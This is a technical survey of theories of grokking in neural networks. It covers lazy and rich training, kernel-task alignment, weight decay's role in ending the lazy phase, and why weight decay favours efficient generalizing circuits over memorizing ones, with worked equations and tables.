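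Besides the ratio, the relative sizes of the layers at initialization also matter. If one layer starts much larger than the other, it barely changes, and nearly all the learning happens in the smaller one. In a nonlinear network, training only the last layer is lazy, but training only the first can still produce new features. Nam and colleagues cite work by Kunin and colleagues, who shortened the grokking delay of a transformer on modular arithmetic by giving its later layers larger initial weights.

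A lazy network can also fail to memorize its training data. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an output scale of 10⁷. It classified only 61.0% of training images correctly, against 99.9% for the ordinary version, because some directions of the linearized problem train extremely slowly. Its test accuracy was 61.7%, against 89.7%. To grok, a network has to be lazy enough to miss the rule at first, but its initial features have to be good enough to fit the training examples.

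### A polynomial task that groks without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues looked for the simplest task in which a lazy phase and a feature-learning phase both occur in one run. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target depends only on the input's component along one hidden direction b:

y(x) = ½(b · x)²

The network has N hidden units with weight vectors wᵢ, and only these weights train:

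f(x) = (s/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The number ε sets how strongly each unit responds to the square of its input. Because φ has only a linear and a squared part, the whole network reduces to two averages over the units, the mean weight vector w̄ and the matrix M, which is the mean of wᵢwᵢᵀ:

f(x) = s w̄ · x + (sε/2) xᵀMx

The first term doesn't help with this task because the target has no linear part. A perfect solution has w̄ = 0 and M pointing entirely along b.

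At the start, the NTK of a wide network is

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)²

A kernel learns some functions faster than others. This one learns linear functions with strength 1/D and quadratic ones with strength 2ε²/D². (The paper's main text has ε in the second expression, but the derivation in its appendix gives ε².) With D = 100 and ε = 1, linear functions are 50 times as easy to learn as quadratic ones. A lazy network would need on the order of D² examples to learn the target, whereas a network that learns features can do so with far fewer. When the number of examples is between those amounts, a network can generalize only after it has learned features.

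The test loss splits exactly into three parts:

test loss = ¼(|b|²/D − (sε/D) Tr M)² + (1/(2D²)) ‖sεM − bbᵀ‖² + (s²/D)|w̄|²

The first part measures whether the weights have the right overall size. The second measures misalignment, or how far M is from pointing along b. The third is the strength of the useless linear term.

Tracking these parts during training shows that the network first fits its training examples with linear functions, because its initial features make those easiest to learn. The linear term grows, and the test loss rises while the training loss falls. After a delay of about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights begin to align with b, the linear term shrinks, and the test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the weight norm rose throughout.

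In these runs without weight decay, the weights keep moving in the late phase because the lazy fit is imperfect and the remaining training error still drives updates. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance the weights must move to fit the labels is about yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of training labels and K is the initial kernel evaluated on the training inputs. This quantity is large when the labels are hard to fit with the initial kernel, and the linear approximation then breaks down.

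### Kernel-task alignment

How well the initial features suit the task is therefore a second control on the delay, separate from laziness. Kumar and colleagues measure it for any task with the kernel-task alignment:

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

Here K and y are computed on the test inputs. The alignment is high when the labels lie along the directions that the kernel learns fastest. In the polynomial task, ε controls this alignment. A smaller ε lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, apparently because poor initial features forced the network to learn better ones.

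They also changed the alignment without changing the network. The eigenvectors of a kernel matrix can be ranked from the fastest to the slowest to learn. They used one eigenvector at a time as the labels for random inputs. Training and test loss fell together with the top-ranked eigenvector. The network grokked with the 70th and did not generalize with the 100th, though in related runs more data made such hard tasks learnable.

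Liu and colleagues attributed the difference between images and modular addition to the quality of the representation. Alignment measures that quality and can be computed before training.

### Changing the output scale instead of the weights

If large initial weights delay generalization by making the network lazy, then enlarging the output should also delay it, even with the weight norm unchanged. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the polynomial task with a two-layer network, varying the initial weight scale α and the output multiplier s separately. Both produced the same trend. The final test loss and the relative distance that the weights moved depended mainly on the product α²s (σ²α in their notation), as expected for a network that multiplies two layers of weights. Halving the initial weights and quadrupling s leaves this product unchanged, so the amount of feature learning stays roughly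 the same.

Modular addition provides a counterexample to the claim that grokking needs a falling weight norm. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased. Other primes between 13 and 31 gave the same result.

The counterexample holds, but the grokking in it is mild. In a plotted run of this kind, the network had fitted every training pair by about 2,000 passes through the data and generalized at around 3,000 to 4,000. At p = 23, the held-out 10% is only about 53 pairs. The result shows that generalization can be delayed without weight decay or a shrinking norm, but the much longer delays in other experiments may have a different cause.

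In the second set of experiments, Kumar and colleagues varied s on tasks that others had used to demonstrate grokking. On MNIST, they used the same enlarged initial weights throughout. The delay shortened gradually as they lowered s, and disappeared at s = 0.0001. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the gap between the training and test curves was almost gone at s = 0.15 and was wider at larger values of s.

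Kumar and colleagues repeated the sweep on Liu and colleagues' teacher-student task and found the same trend, but this result is weak evidence. The delay appears in accuracy, which counts a numerical answer as correct if it is within a chosen distance of the target. Kumar and colleagues showed that changing this distance can create or remove the delay in a single run, while the training and test losses fall together throughout.

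### The objection from transformers

The transformer sweep matters most for the original grokking experiments, but it has a confound. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) traced the confound to the learning rate. Anyone who varies s has to decide how to set the learning rate η, and Kumar and colleagues follow the usual rule for lazy training, η = η₀/s².

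Dividing η by s² suits squared error with plain gradient descent. The output responds to a weight change s times as strongly, and the gradient is also s times as large, so without the division each step would move the output s² times as far. With it, all the networks start training at the same speed.

The transformer trains with cross-entropy and AdamW. Because AdamW normalizes the gradient, scaling the gradient by s has little effect on the weight updates. Dividing the learning rate η by s² makes both the step size and the decay per step, ηλ, about 44 times as large at s = 0.15 as at s = 1. Singh and colleagues confirmed that higher learning rates and stronger weight decay each shorten the delay before generalization, so these changes could account for the whole sweep without any change in laziness.

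They then repeated the sweep with η fixed at 0.001, and the trend reversed, with larger-s networks generalizing sooner. They interpret s here as the inverse of the softmax temperature, which divides the outputs before the softmax converts them into probabilities. Truong held the weight norm fixed and found the opposite, that larger outputs lengthened the delay. The direction of the effect may depend on whether the norm can adjust.

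The same confound weakens another of Kumar and colleagues' transformer experiments. The delay was long at s = 0.5 and λ = 1. Raising λ to 5 removed it, and then raising s to 1.4 brought it back, which they took as evidence that laziness and weight decay work against each other. But if they applied the same rule for η, raising s cut the learning rate, and with it the decay per step, almost eightfold, which more than undoes the fivefold increase in λ.

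The fixed-η sweep isn't a clean test of laziness either. Singh and colleagues chose it because it makes the weight updates about equal in size for every s. In the theory of lazy training, the weights move less as s grows, while the output moves at the same speed. With AdamW and a fixed η, a network with s = 10 moves its weights as far per step as one with s = 1 and its output about ten times as far. Setting η = η₀/s and multiplying λ by s, which neither sweep does, would come closer to the theory because it would make the output's initial speed the same for every s and keep the decay per step constant.

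Singh and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the features in the last hidden layer, roughly the number of independent directions that the features use, on the training examples alone. It changed continuously throughout training. They conclude that the transformer learns features from the start and that grokking in it is more than a switch from lazy to rich training. Effective rank isn't a strict test of laziness, since it doesn't compare the network with its linear approximation. But Kumar and colleagues made that comparison, and the transformer's loss departed from the linearized model's early in training, long before the network grokked. They accept that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

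The size of the activations still matters in the transformer, even if strict laziness does not. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, at various points in the network. The delay before generalization was shortest when they normalized the input to the feedforward layers. In the network without normalization, they also measured the training loss at each step with that input divided by its length. Dividing the input raised the loss sharply during the memorization phase and much less once the network generalized. The memorized solution evidently relied on the size of its activations as well as their direction.

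These objections don't affect the polynomial runs or the addition modulo 23, which used plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. In the polynomial runs, dividing the learning rate by s² only keeps training times comparable, so the sweep of s isolates laziness, and delayed feature learning is a well-supported explanation for the delay. To the extent that the MNIST sweep used an adaptive optimizer, it is open to the same doubt as the transformer sweep. For the transformer, the evidence fits the weaker claim that features change early, at first in ways that help it store answers, and that the features that compute the sum take over later.

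## How weight decay ends the lazy phase

Once a lazy network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is almost zero and barely changes its features. But weight decay still shrinks the weights at every step. Lyu and colleagues proved that in a network with large initial weights, this shrinking hardly affects the predictions for a long time and then changes them comparatively fast. Adding weight decay to the two-weight model shows why.

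### A shrinking initialization scale

The model's output is f = u² − v², its target is 1, and both weights start at α. With weight decay, the training equations become

du/dt = 2u(1 − f) − λu

dv/dt = −2v(1 − f) − λv

Without decay, the product uv stays at α². With decay, the terms in (1 − f) still cancel when the two equations combine, so the product shrinks at a fixed rate:

uv = (αe^(−λt))²

Weight decay in effect lowers the initialization scale α during training. The product uv and the output f together determine both weights, so a model that fits its target at time t has almost exactly the weights it would have reached without decay from the smaller scale αe^(−λt).

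The same holds for the model with one pair of weights per input coordinate. After the fit, Woodworth and colleagues' formula gives its coefficients at every moment, with αe^(−λt) in place of α. Take again the task in which the answer is the first number and the only training example is (1, 0.5) with answer 1. With α = 10 and λ = 0.001, the model fits the example by time 0.01 (time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps). Its error on that example stays below 0.001 from then on, but its prediction for the new input (0, 1) changes a lot:

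| Time | αe^(−λt) | Prediction for (0, 1), true answer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.067 | 0.07 |
| 7,000 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The effective scale falls to 1 at time (1/λ) log α (natural logarithm), which is about 2,300 here. Until then, the model's predictions are those of the lazy solution. Starting from α = 100 would lengthen the flat stretch by about 2,300 and leave the decline after it unchanged.

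### The kernel phase

Lyu and colleagues extended this picture to homogeneous networks with any number of layers L. Training starts at αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed list of weights and α is large. They showed that for a long time the weights stay close to

θ(t) ≈ αe^(−λt) θ̄

The norm of the weights falls steadily while their direction hardly changes. Standard proofs about lazy training don't cover this case because they require the weights to stay near their starting values, and here the norm can fall by a large factor.

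To see why the direction can stay put, undo the shrinking by writing θ̃ = (e^(λt)/α) θ. Homogeneity then gives

f(θ, x) = (αe^(−λt))^L f(θ̃, x)

The factor in front behaves like the output scale s. With α = 100 and two layers, it starts at 10,000, falls to 100 at time (1/(2λ)) log α, and reaches 1 at time (1/λ) log α. While the factor is large, a small change in θ̃, roughly the reciprocal of the factor up to logarithmic terms, is enough to fit the training data, so the linear approximation around θ̄ stays accurate. When the factor gets close to 1, θ̃ has to move by an amount comparable to its own size, and the approximation fails.

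During the kernel phase, the network is a linear model on the features φ(x) = ∇f(θ̄, x). Many linear models fit the same training data, and the theorems identify which one training reaches:

- **Classification.** With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the margin of a unit vector h on example i is yᵢ φ(xᵢ) · h. The network behaves like the h whose smallest margin is largest, called the maximum L2-margin solution.
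- **Regression.** With squared error, the network's output is φ(x) · h for the shortest vector h that fits every training target exactly.

Both results hold at time ((1 − c)/λ) log α for any fixed c between 0 and 1, as α goes to infinity. In classification, the result also requires dividing the outputs by a factor that grows slowly with α, which doesn't change the predicted class.

### After the switch

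The theorems for the later phase involve two other optimization problems. In classification, the problem is

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

In regression, the constraint is instead f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ. Both problems use the network itself, whereas the kernel problems use its linear approximation. They also measure the size of the weights from zero, while the kernel solution keeps the *change* from the shrunken starting weights small. In a homogeneous network, the smallest weights with a margin of 1 point in the same direction as the weights with the largest margin at a fixed norm, so the classification problem is also called margin maximization.

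Lyu and colleagues proved that for any c > 0, as α goes to infinity, the weights (in classification, their direction) come arbitrarily close to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the relevant problem at some moment between (1/λ) log α and ((1 + c)/λ) log α. At a KKT point, no small move that respects the constraints lowers the norm to first order. The global minimum usually satisfies this condition, but a poor local minimum or a saddle point can too, so the theorem leaves open whether the network finds the true minimum-norm or maximum-margin solution. The theorem also covers only one moment in the window, not what happens afterwards.

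The proofs need several further assumptions:

- The network's output is homogeneous in all its weights and twice continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU.
- The starting output is exactly zero on every input.
- λ shrinks as a fixed negative power of α, so a larger start always comes with weaker decay.
- Training takes infinitely small steps.
- Classification has two classes and uses the exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy.
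- A linear model on the initial features can fit the training data. This is reasonable when the network has more weights than training examples.

The switch is sharp in the sense that the transition becomes short relative to the wait before it as α grows, since c can be arbitrarily small. In the example trained on (1, 0.5), the decline lasts a few multiples of 1/λ whatever the value of α, while the wait grows with log α. Even at α = 100, the wait is only 4.6/λ, about as long as the decline. At realistic initialization scales, the theorem explains why the switch happens, and roughly when, better than it explains why the switch is abrupt.

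### A sparse rule in 100,000 dimensions

Whether the switch improves generalization depends on which solution suits the task. Lyu and colleagues tested this on a classification problem with d = 100,000 input coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the sign of the sum of only k = 3 coordinates, some of them negated. The training set has 256 examples. The network again has one pair of weights per coordinate, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

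In the kernel phase, this network approaches the maximum L2-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of *squared* coefficients for a given margin. After the switch, it moves toward the maximum L1-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of *absolute* coefficients. This is because a pair of weights produces a coefficient βᵢ with the smallest squared norm when one of the weights is zero, and that squared norm is |βᵢ|. The smallest squared weight norm for a set of coefficients is therefore Σ|βᵢ|.

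Standard generalization bounds put the number of examples needed on the order of kd = 300,000 for the L2 solution and k² log d ≈ 100 for the L1 solution. The training set has 256. These are upper bounds without their constant factors, so they can't prove that 256 examples are too few for the L2 solution, but a direct estimate nearly does.

With so many dimensions, the training inputs are almost at right angles to each other, and the L2 solution is approximately the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a training example, the example's own term contributes 100,000 towards the right answer, and the other 255 terms add noise of about 5,000, so the solution classifies every training example correctly. On a new input, the three relevant coordinates contribute only 128 or 384 towards the right answer, against the same noise of about 5,000, so the solution gets only about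 51–52% of new inputs right.

The two kinds of norm rank this solution and the true rule in opposite orders. With both scaled to have a margin of about 1 on the training set:

| | Sum of labelled examples | True three-coordinate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared coefficients | 0.0026 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute coefficients (smallest squared weight norm) | 12.8 | 3 |
| Accuracy on new inputs | about 51–52% | 100% |

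With an initial weight norm of 128 and weight decay λ = 0.001, the network quickly fitted its training set but failed on new inputs. Much later, its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%. When Lyu and colleagues instead chose labels that the L2 solution predicts well, longer training made a network that had already generalized stop generalizing, which they call misgrokking.

In this run, the starting norm of 128 across 200,000 weights is only about 0.29 per weight, though that is still large compared with the tiny coefficients of the L2 solution. With α = 0.29, the formula (1/λ) log α is negative, so it cannot give the actual waiting time. The formula omits a constant multiple of 1/λ that depends on the task and on which weights count as α = 1. It is more reliable for comparing two initialization scales on the same task than for predicting the delay in a single run.

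### Matrix completion and modular addition

In matrix completion, a network fills in a table from a few known entries. Lyu and colleagues used a 97 × 97 multiplication table, in which entry (i, j) is ij/97², and revealed a random 5% of the entries, about 470. The network represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are 97 × 97 weight matrices that start at α times the identity matrix.

At that starting point, entry (i, j) of the table responds only to the weights in positions (i, j) and (j, i). Under the initial kernel, different entries are therefore unrelated, apart from mirror images. Lyu and colleagues proved that in the kernel phase, the network fits the known entries and sets every other entry to 0 unless its mirror image is known.

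The later phase favours a different solution because minimizing the weight norm amounts to minimizing the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the table, which tends to select matrices with few independent rows. A multiplication table has only one independent row, since every row is a multiple of the same list. Lyu and colleagues also proved that if training continues indefinitely from a slightly perturbed start, it reaches a global minimum and recovers the table up to a small error. This is stronger than the KKT result, but it requires on the order of d log² d known entries and doesn't guarantee recovery near time (1/λ) log α.

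With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, gradient descent fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell sharply only after about a million. The formula (1/λ) log α gives 230,000 steps, which is the right order of magnitude but about four times too early. The example trained on (1, 0.5) also needs some time after (1/λ) log α to approach the right answer.

Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 97. Their learning rate η was 0.002 and their weight decay λ was 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) is 5 million steps. With α = 1, generalization took around 10 million steps even though log α is zero, which is another sign of the missing constant. Raising α to 100 should add log 100 × 5 million, or about 23 million steps. In their sweep of α, generalization came later at larger α, which matches the direction of this prediction.

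The sweep of λ also agrees with the theory. Stronger decay made the jump in test accuracy come earlier, up to a fairly small threshold. Past that threshold, decay was too strong for the network to keep fitting the training data, and training accuracy collapsed. The theorems do not cover this experiment, because ReLU is not smooth and the task has 97 classes.

Lyu and colleagues also trained this network with λ = 0. Cross-entropy still has a small gradient after the network fits the training data, and in homogeneous networks that gradient alone slowly increases the margin. Test accuracy climbed from about 0% to 100% between times of roughly 10^100 and 10^10,000. The researchers could simulate such times only by dividing the learning rate by the loss, which makes the steps enormous once the loss is tiny. For this network, weight decay speeds up generalization that would happen without it, but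 too slowly to see in an ordinary training run.

### Moving along the set of solutions

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues require a homogeneous network and very large initial weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir drop both requirements. They keep the initial weights fixed and let only λ go to zero.

A network with more weights than it needs has a whole continuous set of weight settings that fit its training data. Boursier and colleagues proved that training with very weak decay has two phases:

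1. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without decay and arrive at a point in this set.
2. On the much longer timescale of 1/λ, they move slowly along the set towards smaller norms.

In the second phase, weight decay pulls the weights straight towards zero. Part of that pull would increase the training loss, and the gradient of the loss cancels it almost completely. The rest is directed along the set of solutions, and nothing opposes it. With τ = λt, the motion is

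dw/dτ = −P(w) w

Here w is the list of weights and P(w) keeps only the part of a vector that runs along the set at w.

Musat, who independently reached a very similar result in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the motion with a model that learns addition from a single example. The model, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with weights (−1, 1) and trains on 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits the example. In the first phase, the weights move to the nearest such pair, (0, 2), where the model predicts 3 + 5 = 10. In the second phase, they move along the line as (1 − e^(−τ), 1 + e^(−τ)), and the prediction for 3 + 5 moves from 10 to 8. In Musat's runs, the training loss was very low after about 10 steps, and the test loss after a few hundred.

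Musat also trained small networks on modular addition and compared the actual change in the weights at each step with the direction along the solution set that lowers the norm fastest. The two agreed best while the test loss was falling.

Boursier and colleagues' theorem covers more networks than Lyu and colleagues' guarantee, which applies to only one moment in training. It also shows that the final weights approach KKT points of the minimum-norm problem as λ goes to zero. If the slow motion along the set ends at a strict local minimum of the norm, the weights finish near that minimum. Log α doesn't appear in the theorem because the initialization is fixed, which makes log α a constant.

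The theorem of Boursier and colleagues requires that the loss is smooth, that the solutions form a smooth surface with the loss rising steeply enough in every direction away from it, and that the training path without weight decay stays bounded. The last condition excludes classification with perfectly separable data, where the weights grow forever without decay. Lyu and colleagues do have a result for that case. The theorem covers only the training path, so it doesn't establish whether solutions with a smaller norm predict new data better.

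Weight decay ended the lazy phase in two experiments. In the first, a network had to recover a 20 × 20 matrix with three independent rows from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. By time 1 it had fitted the known entries, but the matrix it produced had many large singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes. From about time 100, all but three began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the network had recovered the original matrix. In the second, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units fitted 10 points from a curve made of three ReLU units. Its output was at first a jagged line through the points, but by time 100,000 it was a much simpler curve. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, so this run is evidence that the two phases do not depend on smoothness.

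Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot happen in regression without weight decay. If the training loss reaches exactly zero, the gradient is also zero and only decay can move the weights. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial runs generalized late without decay, but those networks still had some training error to remove. The disagreement is therefore partly about how small the training loss must be before a network counts as having fitted its data.

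Norm minimization can happen without feature learning. Musat's example is a linear model, so its features can't change, but it still generalizes late. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves a model of this kind exactly, including momentum, and finds that its test error falls at a rate set mainly by ηλ. A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is therefore weak evidence that a network has switched from lazy to rich training.

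### The training error that weight decay maintains

In a nonlinear network, something has to change the features after the fit, and the gradient of the training loss seems too small to do it. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, point out that weight decay keeps this gradient from vanishing. As decay shrinks the weights, the outputs fall slightly below their targets, and training has to keep correcting them. If the kernel stayed fixed, a homogeneous network with L layers trained on squared error would settle at the following error:

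fraction of the target left unfitted = Lλ / (Λ + Lλ)

The kernel eigenvalue Λ measures how fast the network learns one component of the target. The fraction left unlearned is largest for components with a small Λ, which the current features represent poorly. In relative terms, the remaining error therefore drives feature learning most strongly where better features would help most.

In the example with the single training input (1, 0.5), α = 10 and λ = 0.001, the kernel falls from 1,000 to about 4, while the fractional error grows from 0.0002% to 0.05%. That error keeps the output from decaying and stops the kernel from shrinking any further.

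A lazy network trained with weight decay can't stay lazy and keep fitting its data forever. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) shows that in very wide homogeneous networks with weight decay, both the kernel and the output decay to zero in the strictly lazy limit. With feature learning, training instead ends at a stable solution with a nonzero output. If the kernel in the example could only shrink, the output would fall to half of its target at around time 6,800.

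Pracher and colleagues then model how the remaining error strengthens the kernel along one component of the modular addition task while weight decay weakens it. This part of the theory is less secure because it assumes that correcting a component also makes it easier to learn. They chose this assumption to match what they saw in trained networks, where the kernel kept developing structure suited to addition after training accuracy had reached its maximum.

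Their theory also offers an explanation for sudden jumps in accuracy. The network gets a held-out pair right only once the correct class scores higher than every wrong one. If this happens for many pairs at about the same kernel strength, accuracy rises abruptly even though the kernel grows smoothly.

### Features that change while the loss stays flat

With cross-entropy, the remaining training loss can be large, because a network can classify every training example correctly with little confidence. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ask whether such a network can go on learning features while its training loss stays nearly constant, well above zero. (This Kumar is not the lead author of the paper on lazy and rich training.)

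Two measurements track the features. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variation in the hidden units' activity, across all pairs (a, b), that depends only on the sum a + b. The second is how well a new output layer, fit to the hidden activity on the training pairs alone, predicts the held-out pairs. The new layer never becomes part of the network and is used only to test whether the features could already support generalization.

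Their main experiment trained 20 one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on 80% of the addition table modulo 31. They made the first layer's initial weights 24 times larger than in their baseline formula and the output layer's 24 times smaller. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a window that they fixed before these runs, every network had all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, at around 1.5. Over the same window:

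- Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.
- The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.
- The refit reached 90% accuracy by step 6,500, and the networks themselves between steps 9,631 and 11,665.

The features thus supported generalization more than 3,000 steps before the network's output layer used them well. The timing also roughly fits large initial weights and weight decay, since decay alone takes about 7,000 steps to shrink the first layer by a factor of 24, which falls inside the window.

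Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved two theorems for finite networks and actual training steps, without taking α to infinity or λ to zero. In the first, p is any prime of at least 101, and the network trains on just under half of the table. Throughout the run, it gets every training pair right, and its loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of a network that gives every answer the same probability. Held-out accuracy still rises from zero to 100%, and the Fourier fraction rises by almost 0.1. The second theorem uses a random 80% of the table and holds at any positive loss level, however small, if p is large enough. The refit is accurate from the first step on, while the network becomes accurate only at the end.

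These theorems give precise bounds, but only under restrictive conditions. Each assumes that training starts from specially constructed weights, and neither shows that training from a random initialization reaches such weights. In the first construction, some hidden units respond only to held-out pairs and push the network towards wrong answers on them. Weight decay shrinks these units until the contribution favoring the correct answer outweighs theirs, so the cause of the delay is already present in the initial weights. The first theorem also requires more than 500,000 hidden units for p = 101, while the experiments used 512.

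The optimizer also matters because its updates have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. In deeper networks, replacing the hidden layers' update with an ordinary gradient scaled to a fixed length still led to generalization, but the training loss kept falling while held-out accuracy rose. In a one-block transformer, the training loss failed to fall during that rise only when a multiplier on the output shrank slowly over training. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan held the multiplier fixed, the loss fell as held-out accuracy improved.

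## Why weight decay favours the generalizing circuit

Weight decay moves a network towards the smallest weights that still fit its training data. This helps on new data only if those weights compute the rule instead of storing the answers. Varma and colleagues argue that the smallest weights do compute the rule once the training set is large enough, because computing a rule takes a fixed weight norm, while storing answers takes more with every example. They define a circuit's efficiency as how large an output it produces with a given weight norm. Liu and colleagues credit Rohin Shah, later one of Varma's co-authors, with an earlier form of the idea, suggesting in 2021 that generalizing solutions reach a lower loss than overfitted ones, so training can follow a downward slope in the loss from an overfitted solution to a generalizing one.

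### Three ingredients

Once a network has fitted its training data, cross-entropy still rewards larger outputs, which take larger weights. Weight decay pulls the weights back, so training settles where the two forces balance. If a network contains two circuits that both answer the training examples correctly, the more efficient one ends up stronger. Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are enough for grokking:

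1. A generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit can both fit the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

The third condition explains why the network memorizes first, and the second explains why it doesn't stay that way.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger had already proposed nearly the same list in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023). (In double descent, test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again.) They model a network as a set of patterns, each of which classifies a growing share of the training examples during training. A fast heuristic generalizes well, a slightly slower pattern overfits, and a slow pattern generalizes well. The model reproduces a detail of the division task that Power and colleagues used. The network quickly learns that 0 divided by anything is 0, which lifts test accuracy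 above chance. As it memorizes, its accuracy on test pairs with a nonzero dividend drops below chance. This is probably because each nonzero dividend gives each answer only once, so the answers memorized for that dividend are wrong for every held-out divisor.

Davies and colleagues' model doesn't explain why the slow pattern prevails. If the overfitting pattern gets 0% of new inputs right, the slow pattern gets 100%, and both fit every training example, the model averages them and test accuracy stops at 50%. To reach 100%, they mark the slow pattern as "preferred", on the grounds that the network's inductive biases favour it. They only speculate that weight decay speeds up grokking by hindering memorization. The preference may be for efficiency, which can be measured.

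### What each circuit costs

Let P be the weight norm that a circuit needs for an output of 1, and κ the number of layers. (This κ has nothing to do with Chizat and colleagues' measure of laziness.) In a homogeneous network, an output of w then needs

squared norm = w^(2/κ) P²

With κ = 2, the squared norm is wP². If P² is 1 for the generalizing circuit and 4 for the memorizing one, an output of 10 requires a squared norm of 10 from the first and 40 from the second.

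The loss on a modular addition problem with 113 possible answers, including weight decay, is log(1 + 112e^(−w)) + (λ/2) × squared norm, if the right answer has output w and the others 0. With λ = 0.01, the lowest loss for each circuit on its own is:

| | Memorizing circuit | Generalizing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the right answer | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Squared norm | 34 | 10 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.020 | 0.005 |
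| Weight decay penalty | 0.172 | 0.050 |
| Total loss | 0.192 | 0.055 |

Both circuits get every training pair right, but the total loss of the generalizing one is less than a third as large.

Weight norm moves from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing circuit because the penalty rises more slowly with the generalizing circuit's output. When the network has only memorized, extra output lowers the cross-entropy loss by 0.02 per unit. The penalty on the memorizing circuit also rises by 0.02 per unit, so that circuit has stopped growing. The penalty on the generalizing circuit rises by only 0.005 per unit, which leaves a net push of 0.015 towards growth. As this circuit grows, total output rises and the loss reduction from extra output drops below 0.02 per unit. That reduction no longer offsets the penalty on the memorizing circuit, which starts to shrink. This continues until the loss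 reduction falls to 0.005 per unit and the generalizing circuit produces all the output.

### The simulation with two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues used a simulation with two fixed lookup tables to check that their three ingredients produce grokking. Both tables have the right answer for every training pair. For test pairs, the generalizing table has the right answers and the other has wrong ones. Training adjusts only the strength of each table, and the network gets a test pair right when the generalizing table is stronger.

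To control the speed of learning, they made each strength a product of two numbers. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so a table whose numbers start small grows slowly at first. One number in each pair started at zero, and the other started at 1 for the memorizing table and, in the first two runs, at 0.005 for the generalizing table. They set λ = 0.005 and κ = 1.2.

| Norm for an output of 1 (generalizing, memorizing) | Starting number, generalizing table | Result |
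|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.005 | The generalizing table grows noticeably only from about step 2,500, then replaces the other: grokking |
| 4, 2 | 0.005 | The generalizing table never grows, and test loss stays high |
| 1, 2 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss, with no delay |

The second run removes the efficiency advantage and the third removes the slowness, and neither groks. The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient for grokking, and Varma and colleagues claim no more than that. It can't show that real networks have these ingredients, because the researchers set the efficiencies and learning speeds by hand.

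### One circuit or a mixture

A theorem in the paper's appendix determines whether the less efficient circuit disappears completely. It assumes that the circuits give identical outputs on the training data, that their outputs add up, and that each has its own separate norm. With ordinary weight decay, the lowest loss then depends on κ:

- If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes everything.
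- If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

For a total output of 10, with P² = 1 and 4 as before:

| κ | Squared norm, memorizing only | Squared norm, generalizing only | Cheapest split (generalizing, memorizing) | Its squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 8, 2 | 80 |
| 1.2 | 186 | 46 | 8.9, 1.1 | 43 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 10, 0 | 4.6 |

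With κ = 1, each further unit of output adds more to the weight decay penalty than the last, so the penalty is lowest when the inefficient circuit supplies some of the output. With κ = 3, each further unit adds less, so the penalty is lowest when one circuit supplies all of it. The simulation uses κ = 1.2, so even the run that grokked should keep a ninth of its output in the memorizing table.

The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach. With κ = 3, a network that has memorized and moves 0.1 units of output to the generalizing circuit raises its squared norm from 18.57 to 18.66. The squared norm falls below 18.57 only once the generalizing circuit supplies about 0.5 units. A very small generalizing circuit could therefore fail to grow, even though it needs less norm than the memorizing circuit to produce the same output.

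It isn't clear which κ suits a real transformer. Varma said on the research podcast AXRP (2024) that a network can also strengthen a circuit by duplicating it. Two separate copies double both the output and the squared norm, so κ = 2 regardless of how many layers the circuit has. He also called the theory's fully independent circuits "completely unrealistic". Much of a memorizing network's weight norm is in the same weights after it generalizes, far more than would be expected by chance.

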